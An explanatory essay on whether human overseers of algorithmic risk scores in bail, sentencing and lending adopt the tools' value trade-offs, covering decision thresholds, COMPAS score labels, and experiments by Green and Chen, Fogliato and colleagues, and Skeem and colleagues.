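# Do human overseers check an AI's values or absorb them?

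## What a risk score leaves for a person to decide

Courts, immigration agencies, banks and hospitals use algorithms to estimate the risk that, for example, a defendant will commit another crime, a borrower will default or a patient has a disease. A human overseer usually makes the final decision and can accept, change or reject the tool's output. Institutions often present this arrangement as a safeguard, reasoning that the overseer can use their judgement to protect people if the tool reflects the wrong priorities.

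The safeguard depends on the overseer's priorities staying independent of those built into the tool. Someone who uses a tool every day might adopt its weighting of risk, liberty, fairness and harm, or might follow it for reasons that have little to do with their beliefs. Most of the field evidence on which of these happens comes from courts and immigration detention.

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a man arrested for burglary will wait for his trial at home or in jail. Part of the decision is a forecast of whether he will commit another crime or skip his court date if he goes home. The judge also has to weigh the mistake of jailing a man who would have stayed out of trouble, and who may lose his job over it, against the mistake of releasing a man who goes on to hurt someone. No amount of data about burglars can determine how much worse one of these mistakes is than the other.

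*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in the courtroom, separates forecasting from deciding. In its scheme, a tool forecasts from recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge forecasts from the same facts plus things that no database records, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and fatigue or the defendant's manner adds some noise. In deciding, the judge may also care about deterrence or retribution. If a tool forecasts better than the judge, that is a reason to trust only its forecasts.

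American courts allow pretrial detention when the government's interest in safety outweighs the defendant's interest in liberty. But as the law professors Stevenson and Mayson point out in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, the doctrine does not specify how to balance the two, and there is nothing close to a consensus on how much risk is enough to justify detention.

### The decision threshold

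*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) derives a simple mathematical form of this weighing for a judge who wants to keep expected losses as low as possible. The perceived risk, p, is how likely the judge believes the bad outcome to be after seeing whatever the tool shows. The loss from needless caution, here jailing someone who would have done no harm, is c1. The loss from taking a risk that leads to harm, here releasing someone who does harm, is c2. Correct decisions carry no loss.

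Release goes wrong only if the defendant does harm, so its expected loss is p × c2. Detention is a mistake only if he would have done none, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × c1. The judge is indifferent where the two are equal:

p × c2 = (1 − p) × c1

Solving for p gives the decision threshold:

p* = c1 / (c1 + c2)

Above p* the judge jails the defendant, and otherwise releases him.

Suppose a judge thinks a harmful release is three times as bad as a needless detention, so that c1 = 1 and c2 = 3. The judge's threshold is then 0.25. At that risk, the expected loss is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 for release and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 for detention. A colleague who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad has a threshold of 0.5. If both put a defendant's risk at 0.4, the judge detains him and the colleague releases him, even though they agree on his risk. The threshold depends only on the ratio of c1 to c2, so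 setting them at 10 and 30 would also give 0.25.

No threshold is neutral, since even aiming for the fewest mistakes means setting c1 equal to c2 and the threshold at 0.5. Raw accuracy can also mislead. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that if fewer than 5 percent of arrested people reoffend, a model that never forecasts a new crime is right more than 95 percent of the time. Researchers who want to grade the forecast alone therefore often use the AUC, which is the chance that a tool ranks a random person who reoffends above a random person who does not. The AUC does not depend on a threshold, and it runs from 0.5 for a coin toss to 1 for a perfect ranking. The review reports AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six American pretrial tools, which makes their forecasts useful but far from perfect.

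Forecasters can also build a threshold into the tool. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) shows how to calculate it. If the people who will use a forecast decide that missing a future arrest is twice as bad as wrongly forecasting one, the forecaster puts everyone whose predicted probability of arrest is above .33 in the "arrest" class. If they decide that wrongly forecasting an arrest is three times worse than missing one, the threshold is .75. A judge who later sees only the class is also relying on someone else's decision about how much worse one error is than the other.

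The formula makes strong assumptions, and the one about correct decisions costing nothing matters a great deal for bail. The philosopher Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, drops it and gives each of the four possible outcomes its own value. Let TN be the value of releasing a harmless person, FP of jailing a harmless person, TP of jailing someone who would have done harm, and FN of releasing someone who does harm. The threshold becomes:

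p* = (TN − FP) / (TN − FP + TP − FN)

When TN and TP are zero, this reduces to the simple formula. But jail also hurts the person who would have offended, and Stevenson and Mayson argue that a legal system that forbids punishment before trial has to count that harm in full. They asked survey respondents to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime. The median respondent rated one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. If a month in jail is as bad as an assault, whoever the detainee is, the threshold in Long's version is 1, so a month's detention makes sense only if an assault is certain. The simple formula, which counts no harm from jailing a dangerous person, gives 0.5 from the same survey answer.

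Actual risks are far below either figure. Stevenson and Mayson cite a validation study of COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in several American states, in which even the highest-risk group had a 2.5 percent chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail forty such people for a month to prevent one violent offence. Readers may reject the median respondent's valuation, and the survey leaves out flight risk and the wider costs to families and neighbourhoods. Still, the gap is so large that current detention rates are hard to explain by forecasts alone. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts give a detainee's welfare less weight than a potential victim's without saying so, which would be reflected in c1 and c2.

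Some people object to the balancing itself. Long thinks needless detention arguably violates a right as well as doing harm, and he leaves open how to weigh a risk of violating rights against a risk of harm. Mayson, in *Dangerous Defendants*, asks what statistical risk justifies short-term detention "if any does". A judge who answers "none" has still set a threshold, at the far end of the scale. So the threshold describes how someone treats the two mistakes even if that person has never weighed them against each other and would dislike the idea.

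It is only a rough description of real judges, though. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi read much of the difference between strict and lenient judges as a preference for one mistake over the other, which would mean strict judges have a lower p*. But they also report a 2018 study of bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues, which found that stricter judges jailed extra defendants from across the risk scale instead of simply lowering the cutoff. Judges in that study released people with a 75 percent predicted risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48 percent risk, so some of what looks like severity is probably noisy forecasting.

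This makes overseers hard to study, because researchers can see a judge's decisions but not the judge's own forecast of risk. If a judge jails more people after a tool is introduced, either the judge now perceives more risk or the judge is willing to jail people at a lower level of perceived risk. Court records look the same in both cases.

### How the COMPAS score carries a value judgement

A recommendation such as "detain" requires a threshold, p*. In theory, a risk score only estimates the probability p and leaves the overseer to choose p*. COMPAS is a good test of how well this holds in practice.

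COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, and it comes from equivant, a company formerly called Northpointe. Its risk scores are ranks from 1 to 10, not probabilities. The company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains that the software compares a person's raw score with those of a "norm group" of other offenders and reports which tenth of the group the person falls into. Someone with a 4 looks riskier than 30 percent of the group and less risky than 60 percent. Each agency chooses its own norm group, and the guide warns that if the group consists of highly violent people, a low score on the violence scale may not mean a low risk of violence. A judge who has settled on a threshold of 0.25 therefore cannot tell whether a 6 lies above it without local figures on how often people with a 6 reoffend.

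The guide labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, and a sample report from Northpointe has those words printed directly over the scale. In the guide, "high" means high compared with the norm group, but a busy reader could easily take it to mean high enough to act on. The guide describes a beginner's way of reading the charts as "Big bars, bad – little bars, good", which it calls simplistic but a good place to start.

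In *Code is law*, Engel, Linhardt and Schubert (2024) calculated what would happen if a judge jailed every defendant at or above a given score. They used records that the investigative newsroom ProPublica had obtained on 5,759 defendants in Broward County, Florida, including each person's score and whether they committed a new crime within two years. Among the 1,440 defendants set aside as test cases, a cutoff of 4 would have jailed 577 people who did not reoffend and released 73 who did. A cutoff of 7 would have jailed 239 who did not reoffend and released 275 who did. A cutoff of 9 would have produced the fewest mistakes overall.

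Engel and colleagues call the tool biased against defendants because any cutoff below 9 adds needless detentions faster than it removes harmful releases. Low cutoffs are biased only if the standard is the fewest total mistakes, and choosing that standard means choosing to weight both kinds of mistake equally. Moving the cutoff from 7 down to 4 adds 338 needless detentions and prevents 202 harmful releases, or roughly 1.7 detentions per release prevented. Of these two cutoffs, someone who thinks a harmful release is less than 1.7 times as bad as a needless detention should prefer 7. The judge who puts the ratio at 3 to 1 should prefer 4, because the weighted total of mistakes is 796 at a cutoff of 4 (577 + 3 × 73) and 1,064 at a cutoff of 7 (239 + 3 × 275).

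The three researchers accept this. They built a corrected version of the score that maximises accuracy. On average, it would release 761 of the 926 test defendants who did not reoffend, but jail only 201 of the 514 who did. The researchers decline to call this result better. They object that nobody with the authority to choose between these outcomes ever did so.

The counts have several limits. They show what would have happened under a mechanical rule in one Florida county, and no judge followed that rule. The outcome is any new crime within two years, while bail concerns only the time before trial. Fewer people would have offended in that shorter period, so each cutoff would bring more needless detentions and fewer harmful releases than the counts suggest. For defendants who went to jail, the two years began only at their release, and jail may have changed how they behaved afterwards. Engel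 and colleagues describe a 4 as medium risk and a 7 as high, but the company's own bands put 4 in low and 7 in medium. A judge who jailed only people in the company's "high" band would be using a cutoff of 8, one step from the most accurate, so the labels are less harsh on defendants than the argument implies.

The company says that COMPAS only assesses risk. Its manual leaves the user to define what level of predicted risk warrants denying release, and the 2012 guide supports using professional judgement alongside the score. Engel and colleagues answer that the prediction can influence any judge who does not plainly disregard it, and that judges are not told how many needless detentions a low cutoff causes. When judges decide how much risk of reoffending to accept, they are also deciding, without knowing it, how many harmless people to jail. Engel and colleagues propose that legislators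 or courts openly set how many additional needless detentions to accept for each harmful release prevented, and that the tool be adjusted to match.

The company is right on the narrow point, since a ranking is compatible with any cutoff. But a person can properly weigh the two kinds of mistake only if they know how many of each a cutoff will produce, and neither the rank nor the word "high" provides those numbers. Values also enter well before the judge sees a score. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues that people who design such systems must make trade-offs that reflect values, much as human decision-makers do. The Florida data cannot show whether judges take their cutoff from the labels, which would require studying the judges.

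### Following a tool and coming to agree with it

Suppose a state's law implies a detention threshold of 0.5, but a tool recommends detention for everyone whose risk is above 0.25. Even if its forecasts were flawless, this would be value misalignment, because the tool's threshold would reflect different priorities from the ones it is meant to serve. An overseer whose own threshold is 0.5 should override the tool's recommendation whenever the risk is between 0.25 and 0.5.

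Before the tool arrived, a judge with a threshold of 0.5 would have put a certain defendant's risk at 0.35 and released him. Now the tool recommends detention and the judge jails him. The tool may have raised the judge's estimate of the risk to 0.6, which is an ordinary use of information, and a good one if the forecast is sound. Or the judge may still put the risk at 0.35 and have the same threshold, but go along with the recommendation anyway. This is deference, which means following the tool in a case without any change in one's own values. Or the judge's threshold may have slipped to 0.3, so that jailing a man at 0.35 now seems right. This is absorption, a change in the overseer's own weighing of values towards the tool's, and it should persist after the tool is removed. The difference between deference and absorption matters for what an institution should do next, because a deferring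 judge still has the values that the safeguard depends on, while a judge who has absorbed the tool's priorities would see nothing to correct.

In research on automation, automation bias is the tendency to rely on a tool's output more than its quality warrants, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to rely on it less than it deserves. Both terms concern the amount of reliance and imply nothing about values. An overseer with a strong automation bias may believe a poor forecast and still weigh the two mistakes exactly as before. McLaughlin and Spiess cite experimental work on both tendencies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Both tendencies could still be present, since overreliance by some judges and distrust by others could cancel out in the average.

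There are three main answers to whether overseers check a tool's values or absorb them. On the absorption view, working with a tool leads overseers to weigh mistakes more as the tool does. Experimenters have approached this possibility by studying how people weigh risk. On the penalty view, overseers keep their values but follow the tool because departing from it makes them worse off. McLaughlin and Spiess model this as an added loss for mistakes made against advice, which shifts the threshold an overseer acts on while the advice is there. On the independence view, overseers use the tool's information but still weigh mistakes as they always did.

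These views lead to different predictions about three changes that an agency or an experimenter could make.

| Change | Absorption view | Cost view | Independence view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool goes away | The new weighing persists | Decisions return to the old pattern | Decisions change only because the overseer has less information |
| The recommendation changes but the prediction does not | Little change at first, then drift towards the new priorities | Borderline decisions change at once | No change |
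| Nobody can blame the overseer for departing from the tool | No change | Overrides become more common | No change |

No single row is enough to tell the three views apart. If decisions return to the old pattern once the tool is removed, that counts against absorption but is consistent with both the cost view and independence. If overrides stay just as rare once the blame is removed, that counts against the cost view but is consistent with both absorption and independence.

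Each test can also mislead. An overseer may have learned from the tool which facts predict reoffending, and that knowledge would remain after the tool is removed, just as a changed threshold would. A study of what persists therefore has to ask people how risky they think the defendant is, as well as what they would decide. A changed recommendation is a clean test only if the overseer can see that the prediction has stayed the same. Otherwise they may reasonably treat "detain" as new information about the defendant and respond to it without any shift in values or fear of blame.

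The blame test needs the most care because it must remove only the extra blame that comes from going against the tool. A judge may dread the headlines after a harmful release whether or not a tool exists. That dread is already part of how the judge weighs c2, so removing it would change decisions on any of the three views. Even without the extra blame, departing from the tool could still be a burden, for example because it takes time to write down a reason. The cost view could therefore still be true if an overseer kept following the tool.

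## The view that overseers take on the tool's priorities

At a bail hearing, a risk score puts a number on the danger a defendant poses, but not on his liberty, his job or anything else the judge has to weigh. On the absorption view, that is enough to change how the judge weighs these things, because people tend to give more weight to whatever stands out, an effect psychologists call salience. This could happen even if the tool recommended nothing and its forecasts were perfect.

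If this is how the influence works, it is hard to guard against. An agency can remind its judges that the final decision is theirs, and they can sincerely believe it, while the score still leads them to give danger more weight than they used to. A more accurate tool would not help, and might make things worse by giving judges a good reason to look at the score every time.

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, base their version of this idea on older research. Describing a choice in terms of losses makes people, including judges, try harder to avoid those losses. People also become less willing to take risks when prompted to think about risk, and this includes finance professionals. A risk score plausibly has both effects, since it describes a defendant by the bad thing he might do and appears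 just before the judge decides. More than 100 civil rights and social justice organisations have warned that, for this reason, pretrial tools will lead judges to treat defendants more harshly.

### What a risk tool assumes about punishment

The philosopher Pruss (2021) raises a related worry in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion*, mostly without drawing on psychology. She uses "domain distortion" to describe how a method can change the concepts and aims that people take for granted in the field where they use it. Her example is sentencing, in which a court chooses a punishment for a convicted defendant.

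She first argues that risk tools presuppose legal formalism, the theory that a law has one correct meaning, which a judge can discover and apply to the facts. Legal realists objected in the twentieth century that judges do, and should, draw on things outside the text. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin later took a middle position, that judges interpret the law to make it the best it can be while staying consistent with earlier law. A risk tool gives the same output for the same recorded facts, however much the world or the defendant's situation has changed. Courts that adopt one to limit discretion and make sentences consistent are therefore treating sentencing as the mechanical exercise that formalists describe.

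Pruss also argues that using the tools favors one view of what punishment is for. Some people think a sentence should match what the offender deserves for a past crime, and others think it should prevent future crimes. COMPAS and similar tools use information about schooling, income and family, which may predict rearrest but has little to do with what anyone deserves. A court that sentences on that basis favors crime prevention, whether or not anyone intended it to.

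The second argument is stronger. Two judges can see the same score and still interpret the law differently, so a score alone does not commit a judge to formalism. But judges do care about things other than future crime. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) found that Pennsylvania courts incarcerated 68 percent of people charged with drug felonies and 21 percent of those charged with drug misdemeanours, although the two groups had almost the same rearrest rates, 47 and 45 percent. The judges were presumably responding to the gravity of the offence, a consideration that a risk score could crowd out. If Pruss is right, incarceration gaps like this one should shrink where judges use risk tools.

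One objection is that federal sentencing guidelines had already turned much of sentencing into a table with 258 boxes. Pruss replies that the guidelines deal only with sentencing, whereas a risk tool brings a prediction of future guilt into the punishment for a present crime. Her reply is limited, because judges could consider clinical opinions about the risk of reoffending long before courts had algorithms. She concedes this and leaves open the empirical question of how much further the tools push judges. Her argument is even weaker for bail hearings, where the law already makes the defendant's future conduct a central issue.

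A person can also use a tool without believing what its use presupposes. In *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case about the risk-assessment tool COMPAS, the sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. His statement is weak evidence, because salience could have affected his decision without his noticing, and finding out whether it has this effect requires an experiment.

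### Scores change what people believe

People have to pay attention to a score before it can change how they weigh anything, and laypeople do. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants predicted how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested before trial, and some of them saw a risk score. For each defendant, the researchers calculated the score's influence:

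influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here r is the score, c is the average prediction of people who did not see it, and t is the average prediction of people who did. An influence of 0 means that people ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it. The average influence was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgement. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimate, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Fogliato and colleagues tested for this racial difference in their own experiment and did not find it.

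Later in 2019, Green and Chen ran a larger experiment for *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, in which 1,156 people predicted bail outcomes and 732 predicted loan defaults. They compared giving people no score with five ways of presenting one, such as adding an explanation or having people make their own prediction first. Participants did not adjust their reliance to how well the tool was performing in any of these conditions. But both experiments asked only for predictions, so neither could show whether a score changes how people weigh mistakes.

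### Separating beliefs from weights

The 2021 experiment also asked participants to make decisions. Green and Chen recruited 2,140 laypeople, of whom 1,040 worked on bail cases and 1,100 on applications for government home improvement loans. The government offers these loans to low-income people who cannot get affordable ones from banks, so an official has to weigh the risk of default against the loan's benefits. The researchers told participants about the considerations on both sides.

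Within each task, half the participants saw a risk score between 0 and 100 percent and half saw no score. Separately, three quarters of participants made decisions about 30 people each, and one quarter predicted the risk for 40 people each. The tool never suggested a decision, so fear of blame for going against it is unlikely to explain the results.

No participant both predicted risk and made decisions, because Green and Chen worried that asking deciders about risk would itself draw their attention to it and ruin the comparison with people who had seen no score. Instead, they used the predictors' answers to estimate how risky the deciders thought each applicant was. If a decider saw an applicant's score, Green and Chen took the decider's perceived risk to be the average prediction from people who saw the same applicant with the score. Each average included about 18 predictions.

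They then fitted a logistic regression, which in simplified form is:

log-odds of the cautious decision = a + b × risk + c × shown + d × risk × shown

The cautious decision is to jail the defendant or reject the loan. Perceived risk is measured in units of ten percentage points, and "shown" is 1 if the decider saw the score and 0 otherwise. The full version also allows for differences between participants, between cases, and between earlier and later decisions.

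If a score changes only people's beliefs about risk, c and d should both be zero, because people would respond to any given perceived risk as they did before. A positive c means that people who see the score are more cautious at the same perceived risk. A positive d means that their decisions change more sharply with perceived risk.

In the loan task, the score cut average perceived risk from 38.5 to 24.3 percent, which should have reduced rejections a lot. Instead, they went from 22.1 to 23.1 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. According to the regression, the reason is greater caution, with c at 0.74 and d close to zero. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30 percent, the log-odds of rejection without the score are −4.15 + 3 × 0.60 = −2.35, a probability of 8.7 percent. With the score, they are −2.35 + 0.74 + 3 × 0.05 = −1.46, or 18.8 percent.

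The results were different in the bail task. Perceived risk fell slightly, from 40.6 to 38.9 percent, and detention fell from 44.5 to 42.1 percent. The main change was in d, as people who saw the score jailed fewer defendants they perceived as low risk and more they perceived as high risk.

| Perceived risk | Jailed, no score | Jailed, score shown | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, score shown |
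|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 70% | 81.0% | 89.8% | 50.8% | 75.3% |

Green and Chen simulated decisions about several thousand other defendants and applicants to see how much these shifts matter. If the loan score had changed only people's beliefs, rejections would have fallen from 22.2 to 14.9 percent. With the change in weighing included, they rose to 23.2 percent. In the bail task, the change in weighing lowered detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the gap between them by 1.9 points. So the bail score made people more lenient on average, contrary to the civil rights groups' warning.

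Green and Chen do not know why the results differed between the tasks. They suggest that people already think about risk when deciding on bail, so the score only strengthened that habit, while in the loan task it drew attention to risk, which had been less prominent in people's thinking.

### Only the loan task shows a changed threshold

The perceived risk at which half of people would choose caution can be compared with the decision threshold. In the loan task, the regression coefficients put this risk at about 69 percent without the score and about 52 percent with it. That is roughly like going from thinking a needless rejection is twice as bad as a default to thinking the two are about equally bad. Both figures are extrapolations, since nearly all applicants had a perceived risk below 46 percent when participants saw the score, but the change is in the direction the absorption view predicts.

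In the bail task, the halfway point barely moved, from about 46 to about 45 percent. People who saw the score applied much the same threshold more consistently. This could happen without any change in values, because seeing the same score probably brings people's estimates closer together.

A risk score can make detention rise more steeply with estimated risk without changing anyone's threshold, if it narrows the spread of people's estimates. Suppose everyone jails defendants whose risk they put above 45 percent. In this experiment, different people's predictions about the same defendant had a standard deviation of about 22 points. If the predictions for a defendant average 60 percent and follow a bell curve, about 75 percent of people will jail him. If a score narrows the standard deviation to 15 points, about 84 percent will. For a defendant with an average estimate of 30 percent, the same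 narrowing lowers the share from 25 to 16 percent. The regression shows a similar pattern at these two points, with detention rising from 70 to 79 percent and falling from 28 to 22 percent. The 15 is made up for illustration, but any narrowing would have the same kind of effect.

Green and Chen consider the related possibility that the score only made people more confident in their estimates. They asked participants how confident they were and found no difference. They also argue that if perceived risk has more influence on who goes to jail, it hardly matters whether confidence or concern is responsible. That is fair for what happens to defendants, but the distinction matters a great deal for whether overseers can check a tool's values, because someone who trusts a forecast more and keeps the same threshold has not absorbed those values.

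The bail pattern seems stable. Green and Chen ran a smaller trial with 240 people in December 2019 and repeated it with 250 others in May 2020 to see whether the pandemic had changed how people behaved. The relationship between perceived risk and detention did not differ notably between the two trials.

### Whether the deciders believed the score

Closer agreement cannot explain the loan result, because it would have left fewer people with estimates high enough for them to reject an applicant. The loan result's weakness is instead that it depends on deciders having come to see as little risk as the predictors did.

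If the deciders had ignored the score completely, their perceived risk would have stayed at 38.5 percent and their rejection rate at about 22 percent, which is nearly what happened. The regression would still have assigned them the predictors' new estimate of 24.3 percent, so it would have shown them rejecting applicants at lower levels of risk. The apparent change in how they weighed risk would have come entirely from using the wrong figure for their beliefs.

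Deciders may have absorbed less of the score than predictors did, because they had no accuracy bonus and did not have to enter a percentage. Predictors could earn up to a dollar for accuracy on top of the three dollars that everyone received, and copying the tool was an easy way to earn it. The tool also supplied a percentage they could enter.

Green and Chen concede that the score may have influenced deciders less than predictors, but they argue that this cannot explain why so many applicants became more likely to be rejected. The score lowered perceived risk for 92.3 percent of applicants, but the rejection rate fell for only 52.0 percent of that group. To explain this, they argue, the score would have had to lower predictors' estimates and raise deciders' estimates for almost half the applicants.

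This answer is weaker than it looks because only about 40 deciders judged each applicant in each condition. With so few, chance alone would typically move an applicant's rejection rate by around nine points. About half of the applicants would have had a higher rejection rate even if the score had no effect on deciders.

Another of their results answers the objection better. They compared the change in each applicant's perceived risk with the change in that applicant's rejection rate, and found that each additional point of risk went with an additional 0.42 points of rejection. The deciders were therefore using the score to some extent. But the fitted line also predicts that rejections rise by 2.8 points for an applicant whose perceived risk fell by ten points. Extended to an applicant whose perceived risk did not change, it predicts a rise of about 7 points. If deciders had merely absorbed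 a fraction of the score, rejections should not rise when perceived risk stays the same. So either the score made people more cautious, or the predictors' numbers were a poor guide to what deciders believed in the first place.

The second possibility is plausible because, without the score, predictors put the average risk of default at 38.5 percent, when only 15.3 percent of these borrowers defaulted. Someone who knows little about lending may have a decent sense of which applicants are safer and still greatly overestimate the risk. The score may have corrected the predictors' estimates, while deciders, who never had to give a number, learned from it only which applicants were safer than others. Their overall rejection rate would then have stayed about the same without any change in their priorities.

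### When the same person predicts and decides

Fogliato and colleagues showed 531 laypeople short descriptions of 40 convicted offenders from Pennsylvania. For each offender, participants estimated the probability of rearrest within three years and gave a yes-or-no answer on whether they thought it had happened. They judged the first 14 cases without a tool and later cases with a risk score. The researchers paid them for accuracy on both questions.

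Participants' probability estimates and yes-or-no predictions often disagreed. When participants put the probability below 50 percent, they still predicted a rearrest about a quarter of the time. Only a third of them always said yes above 50 percent and no below it, and most had no fixed cutoff. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), which reanalyses the experiment, also reports that no deterministic rule links the two answers. This makes it risky to infer what someone believes about a case from other people's percentages.

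Seeing the score changed participants' percentage estimates more than their yes-or-no answers. On average, they moved their estimates 37 percent of the way to the score. They changed their yes-or-no answer in 10 percent of cases, and their agreement with the tool's implied answers rose only from 61.7 to 65.4 percent. This is partly because a shift of a few points rarely takes an estimate across 50 percent. But it shows that estimates can change while most answers remain the same, even when nobody is weighing liberty against safety.

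Fogliato and colleagues also report that people turned percentages into yes-or-no answers in much the same way with and without the score. This is the closest their data come to a direct test of whether the score changes people's threshold, and the result was negative. It does not refute the loan result, since predicting a rearrest is different from deciding whether to jail someone. The score might have changed participants' threshold if they had been choosing sentences.

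The experiment also tested whether the score influenced participants' judgement through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Half of the participants saw the score along with the description, while the others had to commit to an answer first and could then revise it. Anchoring should have left those who saw the score at once closer to it, but they ended up an average of 16.1 points away, compared with 13.3 points for those who committed first. People who form their own view first do not necessarily hold on to it more firmly. Participants spent a median of only 10 seconds on each case, so the result may not carry over to judges who know a file well.

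Experimenters could test the loan result better by asking participants for their perceived risk only once, after their last decision, so that the question could not influence any decisions. They could also remove the score for the last ten cases to see whether the extra caution lasts. Green and Chen did neither, and their sessions took about 19 minutes, so even a real change in how participants weighed risk might have disappeared with the score.

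### What participants said about their priorities

After making their decisions, participants in the 2021 experiment divided 100 points among four things that a judge or loan officer should care about. In the loan task, people who had not seen the score gave 41.0 points to the likelihood of repayment and 21.5 to equity. Those who had seen it gave 39.3 and 22.6. In the bail task, people who had not seen the score gave 30.9 points to keeping dangerous people off the streets and 25.8 to freedom. Those who had seen it gave 29.9 and 26.7. None of these differences was statistically significant. When asked directly, people who had seen a score were slightly less supportive of basing decisions on risk.

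Green and Chen conclude that people did not recognise how the score had affected them. This fits the salience account, in which a number changes what people notice while they decide but not what they would endorse on reflection. But one would expect the same result if the score had not affected their priorities at all. And if the effect is real but leaves people's stated priorities unchanged, they have absorbed the tool's priorities only in a shallow sense. An overseer who still believes that equity matters as much as before could, in principle, recognise the drift in their decisions when shown the figures.

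Green and Chen cite their two earlier experiments as further evidence that people fail to notice a tool's influence, but the first, *Disparate Interactions*, gives mixed support. Its participants could generally tell how strongly the tool had influenced their predictions, though they could not tell how accurate it was.

### Judges and the defendant's wealth

All of these participants were laypeople. Green and Chen argue that their findings could still apply to officials, because judges and finance professionals are prone to many of the same framing and priming effects. They also expect differences, since professionals may resent a tool that seems to replace or monitor them.

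*Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 2020) reports an experiment with 340 judges with experience of criminal sentencing. Each judge read one of four versions of a drug case and chose probation, jail or prison. The defendant was either a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree. Half the versions included risk assessment information, which was the same for both men.

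Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary that quotes the article at length, reports the results. Without the risk information, judges incarcerated the poorer defendant 45.8 percent of the time and the richer one 59.5 percent of the time. With it, they incarcerated the poorer defendant 61.2 percent of the time and the richer one 44.4 percent. The average of the two hardly changed, from 52.7 to 52.8 percent, so looking only at overall severity would have suggested that the tool had no effect on these judges.

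Skeem and colleagues think the judges were balancing blame for a past crime against the risk of a future one. Poverty can make a defendant seem less to blame but more likely to reoffend. If the risk information led judges to think more about the future and less about blame, poverty would have started to count against the defendant instead of in his favour. This is a change in how judges weigh values, and it matches Pruss's claim that risk tools shift sentencing from desert towards crime prevention.

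This result is also hard to explain as ordinary learning. The risk information was the same for both defendants. If judges had assumed that the poorer man was riskier, learning that the two were equally risky should have narrowed the gap between their sentences. Instead the gap reversed and became slightly larger.

However, Skeem and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that stereotypes about poverty led the judges to read the same information as a sign of greater danger in the poorer man's case. If so, the judges would have changed their view of his risk by misreading the tool, without adopting its priorities. Green and Chen point out that the experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because it recorded only the sentences.

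The reversal also surprised the researchers, who had tentatively expected wealth to matter equally with and without the risk information, so they came up with their explanation after seeing the result. With around 85 judges for each version of the case, a 15-point change for either defendant is not much larger than chance could produce, although the two opposite changes together are less likely to be due to chance. The researchers chose a borderline case that could reasonably end in probation or incarceration, and they warn that the effect is probably weaker in a real courtroom, where judges have a fuller file and meet the defendant.

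## The view that a recommendation changes what a mistake costs

Suppose two judges each release a defendant who goes on to rob someone. One followed a tool's recommendation to release, and the other rejected a recommendation to detain. The robberies are equally bad, but the second judge will have a harder time explaining the decision to reporters and voters. On this view, overseers anticipate that difficulty and follow a tool more often than their own beliefs and values would lead them to.

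A number alone might make danger more salient. The cost view applies only when overseers receive a recommended action, or a score they read as one, because they can't go against advice they weren't given.

### A penalty for mistakes made against advice

McLaughlin and Spiess turn this idea into a model with a designer, who builds the tool, and an overseer, who makes the decisions. In their bail example, a judge chooses between a safe action, jail, and a risky one, release. The judge has private information from hearing the defendant answer questions in court, and the tool has its own from patterns in a large database. The tool uses its information to make a recommendation. The judge combines that with everything else the judge knows, arrives at a perceived risk p, and picks an action.

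The designer and the judge assign the same loss to a needless detention (c1) and to a harmful release (c2). The judge suffers a further loss, but only for mistakes made against the tool's advice. This loss is Δ1 for jailing a harmless person when the tool recommended release, and Δ2 for releasing someone who does harm when the tool recommended jail.

If the tool recommends jail, the judge is indifferent where

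p × (c2 + Δ2) = (1 − p) × c1

which gives a threshold of c1 / (c1 + c2 + Δ2). If the tool recommends release, the judge is indifferent where

p × c2 = (1 − p) × (c1 + Δ1)

which gives a threshold of (c1 + Δ1) / (c1 + c2 + Δ1). For the judge who thinks a harmful release is three times as bad as a needless detention, added losses of 1 have these effects:

| Tool's recommendation | Loss from needless detention | Loss from harmful release | Threshold |
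|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Jail | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Release | 2 | 3 | 0.40 |

The same penalty moves the threshold three times as far when the tool recommends release, because the penalty doubles the smaller loss but adds only a third to the larger one.

Suppose the tool recommends release and the judge, after taking this into account, puts the defendant's risk at 0.35. By the judge's own values, the expected loss is 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 for release and 0.65 × 1 = 0.65 for jail, so the judge should jail him. The penalty raises the expected loss from jail to 0.65 × 2 = 1.30, so the judge releases him. The penalty changes neither the judge's view of the defendant nor the judge's view of how bad each mistake is for everyone else.

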